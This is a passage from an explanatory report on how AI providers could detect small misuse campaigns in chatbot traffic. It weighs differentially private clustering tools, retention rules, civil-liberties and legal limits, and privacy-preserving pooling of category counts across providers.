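### What Google's private systems miss

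*Urania*, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, shows a similar loss in practice. At its loosest privacy setting, it produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics that a version of Clio found in the same conversations. At its strictest, it produced about 300 clusters and covered only 8%. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5, counting the clustering, cluster sizes and keywords, which is much weaker protection than in the example with ε = 0.1.

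An analyst reading the private summaries might not notice that most topics are missing, because the summaries that remain can be clear. A language model that compared individual summaries rated the private ones better 62% to 70% of the time, partly because they were more focused. Better clustering methods might preserve more topics, but small groups are inherently the hardest to preserve.

Strong privacy protection interferes much less with answering broad questions. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images with a total ε of at most 0.04. They sampled conversations at random from 90 days, grouped them into roughly 800 clusters averaging about 2,600 conversations each, and excluded clusters with fewer than 50. They could still learn, for example,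 that nearly 80% of conversations about viral trends involved pictures of people. Such a study isn't designed to detect an early misuse campaign, which is smaller and more recent than the patterns it measures.

The guarantee in that study covers single conversations, so it is weaker for heavy users. For somebody with 100 conversations in the data, the limit can be as high as 100 × 0.04, or 4. Urania and Google's keyword-based system Calliope have the same weakness.

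*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing categories. The system first looks for categories in the data and keeps those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A language model then uses its general knowledge to suggest others that may have been too rare to pass. This improves answers to ordinary questions about the data but helps little with a new kind of misuse, because the model can suggest only categories that its general knowledge covers.

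None of these systems is designed for daily monitoring. Cohen and colleagues, who built Calliope, say it works on fixed batches of data. They call it an open problem to tell real new trends from noise without using up the privacy budget.

### Traffic that nobody compares

Some traffic never reaches these tools. The table shows which customers' conversations Anthropic analysed with Clio in 2024, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

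| Traffic | Research | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Pro users | Yes | Yes |
| Team and Enterprise customers | No | Not stated |
| API customers who buy from Anthropic | No | A subset |
| Trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements | No | No |

The safety runs presumably also exclude customers who buy access to Claude through a cloud company, since Tamkin and colleagues mention only "first-party" API traffic. The 2026 pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers.

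Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider keeps no prompts or responses. The organisations that get these agreements may be trustworthy, but criminals can steal their API keys, and the users of an application built on such an account may be unknown to both the organisation and the provider. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but to compare requests across accounts later, it would need to keep at least some derived data, such as a daily count for each category.

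For other customers, the length of the baseline depends on retention rules, which differ widely. In 2025 Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who do not opt out of having their chats used for training, as Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. It kept the 30-day period for those who do opt out. That year, OpenAI kept API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Google kept them for 55 days. Google's Gemini app deleted conversations after 18 months by default.

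Five years of data would be enough for the seasonal methods that European health agencies use. But the older data would come only from people who had agreed to training, and fraudsters can opt out. The provider would have to compare this month's consenting users with last year's, which would leave out the accounts it may most want to see. Keeping counts instead of conversations would solve part of this problem, but only for categories that already exist.

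### Objections from civil liberties

The main long-term worry is function creep, in which a system built for one purpose gradually serves others. A tool that can find every account asking for fraudulent rental letters can also find every account asking about abortion or planning a protest. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use a system like Clio for inappropriate monitoring, and the civil-society experts they consulted raised the question of government access. In response, Anthropic restricts access, keeps as little data as possible and leaves out analysis by geography. These precautions are sensible, but the company can change them, and a court order could override some.

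de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, suggests legal safeguards for any monitoring that a government requires. They include scanning only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, deleting records after a fixed time, barring the police from using the data for anything else, and letting people sue over improper access. The first of these would rule out searching for new kinds of misuse, because nobody can define the signs in advance. A compromise would allow open-ended searches of aggregate data but require a stated reason before anyone opens an account.

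Groups can suffer harm even when no individual is identifiable. Anthropic's privacy rules for outside research prohibit results that reveal something sensitive about the members of a small religious congregation. They permit findings about large groups, such as that some Claude users are looking for work. Groups like the Americans who complain about data centres fall between these cases, because their members might object to an investigation even if it exposes none of them. A provider could reduce this risk by recording how often it investigates political, religious or ethnic groups and how often it finds misuse.

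Wrongful bans are the most immediate danger. If a provider banned every account in the rental-letter cluster, 60 of the 100 people banned would be innocent, compared with five of 45 in the narrower cluster. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's existing classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs.

Anthropic has staff review Clio's clusters before any ban, but this helps only if the reviewers start with a fair description. Anthropic warns outside researchers that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A model required to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where nothing is wrong. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of conversations before deciding that a cluster is a campaign, and banned users need a way to appeal.

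### Legal limits

European data protection law does not apply to truly anonymous results. Anthropic checks its research releases against three criteria from draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board. No combination of details may be unique to one person, the data must not be possible to match with other records, and it must not support a specific conclusion about an individual. Anthropic also assumes an attacker like the "motivated intruder" in British guidance, a competent person who will search any public source to identify somebody.

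Safety runs can't meet these criteria, because their purpose is to find particular accounts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies in full. A provider needs a legal basis for the processing. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but the provider must still weigh that interest against users' rights. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects, which is a problem for a system that reads everything to find the unexpected. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, which might include a ban that cuts a freelancer off from paid work.

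Providers have more freedom under US law. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to users' communications, but de Mello Barreto lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and protecting the provider's rights and property. Providers may also disclose information to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies to establish consent, though critics often question whether that is legally sufficient.

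If the government ordered providers to search their traffic, those searches would face a harder legal test than voluntary ones, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not searches a company makes on its own initiative. Courts have upheld the law that makes online services report child sexual abuse material partly because it doesn't require them to look for it. In one of these cases, an appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". In 2018 the Supreme Court also gave greater protection to phone location records held by companies because they reveal so much about a person's life, and conversations with a chatbot can reveal more.

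### Campaigns that use several providers

A banned operator can open an account with another provider, and a careful one may use several providers from the start, as the dating-app studio did. Suppose the forty rental fraudsters split equally among four providers of the same size. Each provider normally sees five accounts a week asking for letters from an owner abroad and now sees 15. Each provider's scan score is 6.5, below the 9.3 of New York's strongest diarrhoea signal by home address. If the four providers add their counts, they get 60 accounts against 20 expected, and the combined score is 25.9.

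Pooling helps much less with a broad category. If each provider sees 70 accounts asking for any rental letter instead of 60, the score is 0.8 for each one alone and only 3.2 for all four together.

Privacy noise can cancel the benefit of pooling. If each provider adds its own noise at ε = 0.1, the fraudsters' excess in the narrow category shrinks to 1.4 standard deviations of the pooled count. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of several private numbers, would let the companies add noise once to the total. The excess would then be 2.7 standard deviations, which is still marginal. At ε = 1, it would be 7.6 standard deviations even with separate noise, but a year of weekly counts would give each account a total ε of up to 52 by simple addition. The companies would have to choose between weak formal privacy, less frequent releases and missing small campaigns.

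### How health departments share, and what AI companies do

Health departments can pool data partly because US states require doctors and laboratories to report listed diseases. Federal privacy law also lets hospitals give patient information to public health authorities without the patient's consent. The CDC combines emergency-room data from most of the country. Internationally, governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency.

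AI companies have no comparable system. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" about the operations in its September 2026 report, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to one of the influence operations. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such sharing helps a company look for a campaign that another has already found, but it does not reveal a campaign too small for any company to notice on its own.

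de Mello Barreto considers two legal models. The first is the US law on child sexual abuse material, under which online services must report what they find to a central organisation. A similar duty for AI misuse would create one place to collect cases, but companies might respond by looking less, or by adopting encryption that prevents them from looking. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower California law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It covers critical incidents such as catastrophic harm, so it would not apply to rental fraud.

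The second model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above a set amount. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records. Later US law also lets banks exchange information about suspected money laundering with some protection from lawsuits. That provision may be the most useful precedent for AI companies, which might otherwise worry about privacy claims and competition law. But banks can report a payment because it exceeds $10,000, while AI companies have no comparable threshold for text such as a landlord's letter.

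### What providers could share as counts

Much of the benefit of pooling doesn't require sharing conversations or names.

| What providers share | What it makes possible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly number of accounts in each category | Noticing a rise across several services | Small counts may expose people |
| Description of a new category | Searching for it in their own traffic | Distinctive wording may identify a group |
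| Scrambled payment or phone details | Finding the same operator elsewhere | One wrongful ban may spread to every provider |
| Conversations | Judging the case directly | Full exposure of the users |

Counts also reveal how much business a company has, and Tamkin and colleagues note that competition already discourages providers from publishing usage data. A company could instead report how many standard deviations a category is above its baseline. For four providers of equal size, adding these scores and dividing by two gives roughly the same evidence as adding the counts.

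Counts can't show whether ten accounts at one company and ten at another belong to the same people. A campaign would therefore look the same as a harmless rise in use, such as when a new film or a tax deadline raises counts everywhere on the same day. Matching scrambled payment details could distinguish the two, but these details are still personal data under the GDPR because the companies can use them to single out a customer. It would be safer to match them only after a pooled count had triggered an alert, and only for accounts in the category concerned.

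The companies would also have to use the same categories. Hospitals can pool data on respiratory complaints because they roughly agree on what counts as a cough, but one provider may label as "business writing" what another labels "rental letters". The first company to notice a new fraud would have to send the others a description and ask them to recount the past month, as far as their stored data allow.
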